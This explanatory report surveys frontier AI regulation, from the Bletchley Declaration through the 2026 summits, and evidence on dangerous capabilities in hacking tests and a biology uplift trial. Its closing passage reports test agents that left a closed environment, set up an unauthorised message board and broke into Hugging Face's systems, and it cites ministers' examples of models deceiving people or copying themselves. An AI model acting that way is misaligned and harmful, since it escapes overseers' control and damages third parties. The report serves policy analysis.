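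### One model and three users

Suppose a general-purpose model is available through a website in a country that regulates AI only by sector. A hospital uses the model to draft discharge letters for patients. A computing student uses it to learn how attackers break into networks. A criminal uses it to break into hospital records and lock them until someone pays.

Sector rules work fairly well for the hospital. Health regulators know where it is, privacy law protects its patients' records, and the threat of a negligence claim gives it a reason to have a doctor check the letters. If the hospital used the model for diagnosis, medical device law might apply too. The student needs little regulation beyond the university's own rules.

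The criminal is harder to deal with. Hacking and extortion are already crimes, but no sector regulator supervises criminals, and this one may live abroad. The government can require hospitals to improve their security, which would help. But a hospital can't control how the model answers other people, while the developer can train it to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argues more generally that developers know more about their models than their customers do, and that only developers can change the training data or teach the model to refuse. Under sector rules alone, the developer may have no duty to do any of this.

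A frontier rule would not solve the problem completely, because the student, the criminal and the hospital's security staff might all type the same question. Refusing all three would fail the student and the security staff, but answering them all would help the criminal. The developer would still have to compromise, such as by giving fuller answers to people who prove who they are.

An attack on one hospital would also fall short of a severe risk as defined here. Ordinary policing and better security may be enough to deal with it. The case for frontier rules is much stronger if a model could find a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use, because an attack could then spread before anyone had time to fix the flaw.

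Ritchie and colleagues argue that regulators can have rules for both frontier AI and its uses, although people who prefer to regulate uses sometimes treat the two approaches as alternatives. They note that many industries have rules at several stages. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor still has to prescribe it properly. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots each have their own duties. The comparison is imperfect because a general-purpose model, unlike a medicine, has no single intended use to test it against. Wang and Barocas's criticism that general rules would be broad but shallow therefore applies here, though it is stronger against a general duty to prevent harm than against a duty to test for a few specified dangers.

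Ritchie and colleagues add a more speculative reason to regulate developers. If thousands of products come to depend on a few models, a fault in one model could affect all its users at once. They compare this to the position of large banks, which governments supervise directly because so much else depends on them.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier regulation should have at least three building blocks. The first is a government-supported process for writing safety standards. AI developers, academic researchers, ethics and safety experts, and consumer representatives would take part and revise the standards as the technology changed. Some standards could later become law.

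Regulators would also need information about what developers are doing. They could get it by requiring companies to report on their models, by auditing them, and by protecting employees who report safety problems. Collecting this information would carry some risk, because it would also be valuable to a thief or a hostile state. The paper therefore advises regulators to collect only what they need and let few people see it.

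The last building block is a way of making companies comply. Anderljung and colleagues consider voluntary certification, an authority that can fine companies, and licences. A company might need a licence to release a model, as drug makers need approval to sell a new medicine, or even to develop the model in the first place. American law already requires permission for some risky research, including test flights of experimental aircraft and work with certain dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues would require licences only for the highest-risk activities, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

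Schuett and colleagues regard voluntary measures as useful but insufficient. They argue that competition gives developers a reason to spend too little on safety, and that other people would bear most of the cost of a disaster. That cost could be more than the company could ever pay, so the threat of being sued would not be a strong enough deterrent. They also argue that democratic governments should have a say in technology that may transform society.

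The proposed standards require developers to assess each model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably people can control it, and to let outside experts examine it. The results would determine how the developer may release the model. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four classes of risk:

| Result of the assessment | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Releases the model without extra limits from frontier rules | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions |
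| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Limits who can obtain the model's parameters and monitors it closely, perhaps for 12 months | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas |
| Some severe risks, but also some safe uses | Checks users' identities, restricts some uses and further training, and monitors strictly | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them |
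| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably prevent | Does not release the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it | An assistant that can design a new pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

An assessment should count only the danger that the model adds. A model is not dangerous merely because it repeats weapon instructions that are already easy to find. The developer would also repeat a shorter version of the assessment after release, for example every three months, and reclassify the model if new information made it look more dangerous.

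Some company practices now resemble these proposals. For example, Anthropic's different terms of access for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are close to the treatment proposed for a model with some severe risks and some safe uses. However, the examples are out of date. Fable 5.2 solves open problems in physics, so it clearly has new ideas and no longer fits the description of the uncertain class.

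The boundaries between the classes are also vague. The authors do not say how confident a developer must be that its safeguards work. They suggest that a model whose risk is uncertain could move to the safest class if no clear evidence of severe risk appeared during the monitoring period. But a year without such evidence does little to rule out a rare disaster or to show what users might achieve later with better tools.

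### The cost of a duty on many firms or a few

Frontier rules are meant to place the heaviest duties on the companies whose models could do the most damage and that have the most money to prevent it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers differ greatly in how many people they employ and how much they spend on each model. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone. A company that can afford this can presumably also afford a serious safety assessment.

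The following calculation uses invented numbers to compare a duty on every AI firm with a duty on the leading developers. Suppose a country has 20,000 firms that develop or adapt AI, and severe risks from their models cause an expected $4 billion of harm a year, averaged over many possible years, most of which would have no disaster. Ten of the firms build models that account for 90% of the expected harm. The government can require a basic assessment from all 20,000 firms or a thorough one from the ten. Suppose also that either kind of assessment prevents a tenth of the harm from the models it covers, an assumption that favors the wider duty.

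| Invented figures | Duty on 20,000 firms | Duty on ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per firm each year | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Total cost | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected harm from the models covered | $4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Harm prevented | $400 million | $360 million |

The wider duty prevents slightly more harm but costs ten times as much, and its cost is greater than its benefit. It is also harder on small firms. The basic assessment would cost 5% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $1 million, while the thorough one would cost 0.1% for a developer that earns $10 billion.

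The result depends heavily on premise 2. If the ten developers' models accounted for only 10% of the expected harm, the narrow duty would cost $100 million and prevent $40 million in harm. With these numbers, the duty is worthwhile only if their share is above 25%. The result depends just as much on the $4 billion figure, and nobody knows how to estimate the real one. Wang and colleagues point out that there is so little historical data on catastrophic harms that giving them a precise probability is nearly impossible. The calculation would also differ for harms such as biased hiring, which come from thousands of firms and would mostly not be covered by a duty on ten developers.

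Ritchie and colleagues answer a related objection, that frontier AI matters too much to the economy to burden it with rules. They argue that most of the economic gains will probably come from businesses and people using AI, and that developers will keep only a part of them. If so, light rules matter more for the many firms that use AI than for the few that build the largest models. But this assumes that developers will not pass on much of the cost of the rules or delay useful models for long.

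### The authors' own doubts

Anderljung and colleagues list many ways their proposal could go wrong, some of which concern its assumptions. They do not know how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive, or whether AI will help defenders more than attackers. They would put more effort into regulating uses and protecting society against attacks if millions of people could one day build a frontier model.

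They also accept that regulation has costs and will slow some useful innovation. They tentatively think a narrow rule can still help innovation overall, because a small company can build a product on another developer's model with more confidence if that developer deals with the most serious dangers.

A licensing system could concentrate power in the few companies that hold licences. To counter this, the authors would combine licensing with strong competition powers and support wide access to low-risk, socially useful AI systems. They would also clearly exempt models below a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP, so that academics and small developers need not worry about the rules. These measures would protect people who use AI or build small models, but would do less for a new company that wants to compete at the frontier. The authors also suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

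Their answer on abuse by governments is less complete. Regulation is supposed to move power from private companies to governments that answer to the public. But officials who can block a model could use that power for narrow political purposes, and an authoritarian government could do worse. Anderljung and colleagues say the system would need checks and balances, and that governments should have only the powers they need. They don't specify what those powers are or who should hold them. They also worry that regulators who rely on the industry's expertise may come to favour its interests.

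Developers might move to countries with laxer rules. The authors suggest applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, wherever the company is based. A company could then avoid the rules only by giving up its customers there. This should work better for a large market than for a small one, and Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that companies might leave the United Kingdom instead. They recommend basing UK rules on commitments that companies have already made and on the EU's requirements. These measures would do little about an open-weight model from a country without such rules, since anyone could download it.

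Anderljung and colleagues present frontier rules as one part of a wider set of policies. They say governments should urgently address the harms of current AI systems, and that rules for particular sectors remain valuable. They also want society to be better protected if a dangerous capability spreads. For example, companies that make DNA to order should check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen, whether or not the customer used a frontier model.

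## What the Bletchley Declaration says about frontier AI

A few months after Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal, the United Kingdom invited about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The Declaration's wording supports only part of the argument for frontier rules, although supporters can cite it as a sign that governments accept their argument.

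### General concerns first, then the frontier

The Declaration begins with the benefits of AI and the areas where it is already used, such as housing, employment, health and the courts. The signatories accept that AI also poses "significant risks" in those areas. They list concerns including human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy, and add the danger of deceptive content. They call all of these issues "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

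The signatories turn to frontier AI only in the next paragraph, where they see "particular safety risks". The word "particular" marks these risks as distinct without ranking them above the others. The signatories come closer to a ranking at the end of the paragraph, where they mention "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and describe a deeper understanding of the risks, and of how to address them, as "especially urgent". So they thought it urgent to address everyday harms and especially urgent to understand frontier risks. That difference made some sense in 2023, because investigators already knew how to look for bias in a hiring tool, but methods for testing whether a model could help to make a weapon were new.

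The signatories say frontier risk could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which roughly means that an AI system might pursue something other than what people wanted. Much like Anderljung and colleagues, they are concerned because nobody fully understands frontier AI's capabilities, which makes them hard to predict. They worry most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they also mention disinformation, which frontier AI "may amplify". Much disinformation would fall below the level of severe risk, so even the declaration's paragraph on frontier AI covers some lesser harms.

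### A definition that includes some narrow AI

Before the summit, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and that equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day (quoted in the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*). The Declaration uses almost the same definition but adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

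The clause makes a difference for, say, a tool that can design new proteins for medicines but could also design a toxin. The tool can't write an essay or plan a cyberattack. It could count as frontier AI under the Declaration, but Anderljung and colleagues would exclude it however dangerous it was, and deal with it through other laws.

Whether the protein-design tool counts as frontier AI depends on how one reads the end of the definition, which requires systems to "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If this requirement covers narrow AI as well, someone has to decide which capabilities to compare, because the tool is far behind a leading chatbot on most tasks but far ahead of it on proteins. If the requirement covers only general-purpose models, any narrow AI that could cause harm might qualify, including a biased loan-scoring model. Only the word "relevant"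 would then exclude the loan model, and the signatories do not explain what it means. They probably had in mind tools that bear on the dangers they name, such as those in biotechnology. That reading would include the protein-design tool but not the loan model.

The definition also combines the two senses of "frontier". The part about general-purpose models is relative, since it compares them with the best available, while the part about narrow AI uses the risk sense, which depends on what a system could do to people. The relative part is ambiguous because "today's" might refer to November 2023 or to the day someone reads the text. A model released in 2026 would only have to equal the leaders of 2023 on the first reading, but would have to match Claude Fable 5.2 on the second.

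Six months later, at the next summit, in Seoul, AI companies promised in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) to assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. The commitments' definition of frontier AI again omits narrow AI. It covers systems as well as models, and refers to "the most advanced models" without the word "today's".

| Source of the definition | General-purpose AI covered | Protein-design tool |
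|---|---|---|
| UK government, before the summit | Models that equal or surpass the day's best | Out |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Foundation models that could pose severe risks | Out |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Models that equal or surpass "today's" best | Probably in |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Models or systems that equal or surpass the best | Out |

The three "out" verdicts assume that the tool is narrow, and as the example of AlphaFold 3 shows, experts can disagree about that.

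The broader definition did little harm in the Declaration, which stated governments' concerns without imposing obligations on companies. A regulator with the power to fine companies would need a much clearer test. Before the Seoul summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, pointed out that the Bletchley signatories had agreed no criteria for telling systems that pose catastrophic risks from other AI. It proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. But that threshold would reopen the gap that the clause on narrow AI had closed, because a specialised biological tool can be dangerous with much less compute than a leading general-purpose model needs.

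### What the signatories agreed to do

The strongest verb in the Declaration is "resolve", which the signatories use four times. They resolve to work together on AI that is safe and "human-centric", to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support an international network of research on frontier safety, and to continue a global dialogue. None of these is a rule for companies. The text contains no licensing requirement, compute threshold, ban, deadline or penalty, and it does not require signatories to pass a law on frontier AI.

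The signatories use moral language about frontier developers, affirming that these developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, especially those that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". Developers should meet this responsibility through safety tests, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The signatories also "encourage" all relevant actors to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Making developers responsible puts part of the burden on them instead of leaving it all to the hospital, bank or criminal that uses the model. But the signatories do not say what should happen to a developer that ignores this responsibility.

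The Bletchley Declaration lets each country decide how to classify AI risks. It states that a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation could include "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A country could therefore create a special class for frontier models, classify AI by use, as many rules for medical devices and hiring do, or combine the two. It could also have no such classes, since the declaration states only that an approach "could" include them. The governments at Bletchley wanted this freedom because their policies already differed. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that they discussed the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, as well as voluntary measures and an executive order in the United States, China's governance framework and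 British plans for regulation.

The summit also had results outside the Declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a plan for governments to test the next generation of models before release. The companies agreed to support independent testing, and the governments promised to develop their own testing "depending on their circumstances". The countries present also backed a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, which became the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

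Some people at the summit wanted to go much further. The chair's summary records a suggestion that governments should, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The summary lists these as matters for future summits, which is good evidence that governments had not agreed on them at Bletchley.

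### Frontier-only regulation or a frontier focus

In the Declaration, governments affirm that it is necessary and urgent to address AI risks other than those from frontier AI. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), uses much weaker wording. It describes frontier AI as the systems "where we face the most urgent and dangerous risks" and gives the other risks a single sentence, which says that countries "also noted" them and mentions bias and privacy as examples. The press release thus encourages readers to see the Declaration as an endorsement of frontier-only regulation, in which governments regulate the most capable models and leave other AI alone.

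The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration promise to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", and they want their research on frontier risks to take place within "a wider global approach to understanding the impact of AI in our societies". They never suggest that AI outside the frontier should go unregulated. A government that regulated only frontier models could cite the freedom the Declaration gives each country, but it could not claim that the other signatories had recommended its choice.

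A second reading, that the Declaration endorses a frontier focus within broader governance, fits the text much better. But it can make the text sound more balanced than it is, because the signatories' plans for the two kinds of risk are very different. For frontier risk, they set out an agenda of shared evidence, national policies, testing tools and a research network. For fairness, privacy and the other issues, they mostly welcome what other international bodies are doing. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but if they don't, calling these issues "critically important" achieves very little.

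Even on the second reading, the declaration does not support separate frontier rules. In terms of the previous section's argument, the signatories accept that AI risks differ in kind and size, and that some of the worst arise with the most capable general-purpose models. But they also include dangerous narrow AI, so they do not say that the worst risks arise mainly with those models. They take no position on whether rules on uses could contain these risks, or on whether regulators could identify the developers at a bearable cost. They do not conclude that frontier models need their own rules, and what they accept gives them no basis for doing so.

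The Bletchley Declaration shows that governments with very different interests, including the United States and China, were willing to treat frontier risk as a real problem. But it is weak evidence that the risk is large, because diplomats choose words that everyone can accept and few of the signatories could test a frontier model themselves.

### Critics of the summit's agenda

Shortly before the summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress (the federation of British unions), sent an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. They called the summit a missed opportunity, saying it focused on speculative dangers from frontier systems and gave the companies that build them too much influence, while workers and communities already affected by AI had little say.

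Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, called on governments to deal with the full range of AI risks in a speech in London on the day the governments agreed the Declaration. She accepted that AI might threaten humanity as a whole, but argued that the threat is also existential for an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm.

Some people who welcomed the Declaration had similar concerns. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directed a research programme on AI's future risks at the University of Cambridge. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he called the text an important step and was glad that countries from Kenya to China had agreed to it. But he warned that attention to emerging frontier risks "must not detract" from work on bias, privacy and other harms, many of which already affect vulnerable communities. Before the summit, experts at Pinsent Masons had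 urged governments and regulators to clarify how existing law applies to the AI that people already use.

The organisers replied in the chair's summary that work on frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. The summary reports that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency. It also says that the UK's new AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models, would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

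This reply answers the objection that the two aims contradict each other, but the critics' main point was that ministers' time, places at a summit and research money are limited, so more for one problem can mean less for another. They were right that the summit was narrow. Three of its five official objectives mentioned frontier AI by name, and none mentioned bias, privacy or work. But a two-day meeting about everything would probably have achieved less, and other international bodies were already discussing those subjects. The Council of Europe, for example, was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. Whether the summit's narrow focus harmed work on other problems depends on what governments did elsewhere, which neither the Declaration nor the summary can show.

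### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit in May 2024 broadened the agenda and strengthened the language on frontier AI. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), whose title lists innovation and inclusion alongside safety. They recognise the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. This wording drops the word "strong" from the Bletchley Declaration but extends the responsibility to companies that deploy frontier AI.

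The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into much more detail in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help a non-state group develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models available in their countries. This is closer to endorsing frontier rules than anything in the Bletchley text, though "frameworks" could still be voluntary.

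The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. Brazil, China and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but the ministers' statement does not list them. China's absence matters most because several leading developers are based there.

The emphasis changed at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the joint statement was on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Business Standard reports that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, speakers stressed the benefits of AI more than its dangers, which raised doubts about the future of the commitments companies had made in Seoul.

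The main text of the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February 2026, does not contain the words "frontier", "safety" or "risk". It deals with access to AI, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. Its closest passage to the Bletchley text is about security. The Bletchley Declaration described a deeper understanding of frontier risks as "especially urgent", whereas the New Delhi declaration says that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

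The New Delhi text won far more support than the Bletchley one. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 88 countries and international organisations as signatories, including the United States and China. It also criticises them for avoiding the fact that a handful of economies and companies hold the computing power, data and expertise needed to build frontier models. The word "frontier" was still used elsewhere at the summit. The Global Government Forum describes two voluntary promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

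### The return of the frontier in late 2026

Seven months later, on 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an international statement with "frontier" back in its title. It had 22 signatures, from leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories say that AI systems had recently got around the safeguards on tests and broken into real computer systems. They want companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

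The world leaders' call for global oversight of frontier AI goes well beyond the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments only affirmed that developers should test their systems. But it is a request and not a law. It does not specify the thresholds or create the institution it asks for, as the Hindustan Times notes in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders still had no thresholds for severe risk to cite, more than two years after ministers in Seoul had set out to identify them.

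On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments included France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way of shutting down models within their control, even during training. They also acknowledge that users can strip the safeguards out of open-weight models, a problem the Bletchley text does not mention.

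The companies also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment adds little in a country whose authorities have no such standards, though it sounds much tougher than the language of 2023. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the content was what people needed but would never work without regulators to follow it up. Outsiders may find the reporting duties easier to check, because the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

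Neither the United States nor China signed either statement. Google and Meta did not sign the November one, according to BetaKit. President Trump set out the American position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the September call launched. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him as rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

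The two countries have instead begun to deal with the subject directly. Later in September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed to create a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet working. The accord in VOA's headline is about protecting AI supply chains from theft and coercion, not about testing models. Britain may try to bring more countries together in 2027, when it will lead the G20 group of large economies. The Cyprus Mail reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use that position to discuss AI and sees "huge risks" in frontier models.

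Some international statements still refer to frontier AI, but fewer governments endorse them. Of the main summit texts and the two frontier statements of 2026, the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones that both the United States and China endorsed. The Bletchley Declaration contains no specific commitments for either country, and the New Delhi declaration does not cover frontier AI.

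The 2026 statements are also narrower than the Bletchley text. Neither includes the Bletchley list of concerns about fairness, bias and privacy, so they come closer to treating frontier AI as a separate subject, though their signatories do not suggest that other AI needs no rules. Neither statement defines a frontier model or mentions narrow AI. The maker of a protein-design tool could use the Bletchley wording to argue about whether the tool was "relevant", but nothing in the 2026 statements settles whether they apply to it.

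## Whether the gravest risks come from the most capable models

The argument for separate frontier rules depends most on the premise that some severe risks arise mainly with the most capable general-purpose models. People who accept this premise may mean that new severe risks appear first at the frontier, that most severe risk lies there at any given time, or that all of it does. These claims need different evidence. If the newest model passes a test of a dangerous capability that older models fail, a new risk has probably appeared first at the frontier. But that result can't show that most of the risk is there, because the amount of harm also depends on who can use each model and how well potential targets protect themselves.

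### Successive models on hacking tests

The clearest evidence comes from hacking, because researchers can build a simulated company network, tell a model to break into it and see how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it within the margin of error, scoring 71.4%, while the earlier GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%.

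Each of these tasks covers a single skill, whereas a real attack may involve dozens of steps on many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network that it thinks would take human experts 20 hours. In December 2026 it published results from a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", in which the network has stronger protections and AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, has its own set of challenges, FrontierCyber, on real software and hardware. In all three tests, newer models did much better than older ones.

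| Test | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps | Claude Opus 4.6 never finished and averaged 16 steps |
| FrontierCyber, "hard" challenges | GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% | GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 17% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 that ran to the end | GPT-5.6 Sol never finished |

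The models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the "elite" challenges. The Zero Energy result also needs qualification. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

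These qualifications make it hard to judge what the models could do to a real company. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he did not take the test as proof that they could reliably break into any well-protected network. The qualifications matter less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same simulated network.

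AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could do tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months for leading models since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. The figures for the longest tasks are uncertain, because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

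A single break-in at a large company's network would rarely cause severe harm in the sense used here, but an attack on a power station might. AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to complete it, but a later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network was also small and undefended, so the result is an early warning rather than a measure of the danger to real power stations.

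### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in important software. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra in August because the model had reached "critical" hacking abilities in safety tests.

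A company loses sales when it withholds a product, so these decisions suggest both companies took the risk seriously. But a company can also benefit from a reputation for building alarmingly powerful models, and sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on many tests, had been released without causing a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence and separates two abilities an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and exploiting it. On a combination of about fifteen tests, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that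 Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation.

The evidence is more mixed on finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used code library, and raised four false alarms, though curl's maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

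These results weaken the premise, but by less than they appear to. AISLE tested small models on flaws that Mythos Preview had already found, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding one in a large program that may have none. The curl result suggests that older tools were already good at finding flaws, but those tools may not have been small or cheap. An attacker also has to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could often write exploits that let an attacker run any code, whereas the company's earlier models rarely could. If exploitation is the harder step for attackers, the newest models increase the danger by more than a count of discovered flaws would suggest.

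### Novices in the laboratory

Researchers have directly tested whether leading models help novices in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

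Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

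Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also more likely to reach almost every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices somewhat, but they are unlikely to have made success several times more common.

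The participants' experience suggests why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. *From benchmark to bench* suggests that models that outscore experts on written biology questions can still be poor teachers of laboratory work.

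Tests done at a computer don't measure this physical skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people who could program did longer computing tasks, usually one each. Such a study can measure whether a model helps someone find the right answer, but not whether that person could keep a dish of cells alive.

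The laboratory trial is a poor guide to the worst that could happen. It may overstate the danger because it supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But it may also understate the danger, because the models are now more than a year old and an experienced biologist might get much more out of them than a novice.

The trial also compared leading models with the internet rather than with smaller models, so it cannot show whether the danger rises with capability. It is evidence against the claim that the frontier models of mid-2025 had already made novices capable of producing viruses. This finding is compatible with several companies' decision to add safeguards that year, because they said only that they could not rule out meaningful help from their models.

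### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 several leading models broke into real organisations' systems without being told to. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, roughly 700 agents took part. They were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but set up an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems.

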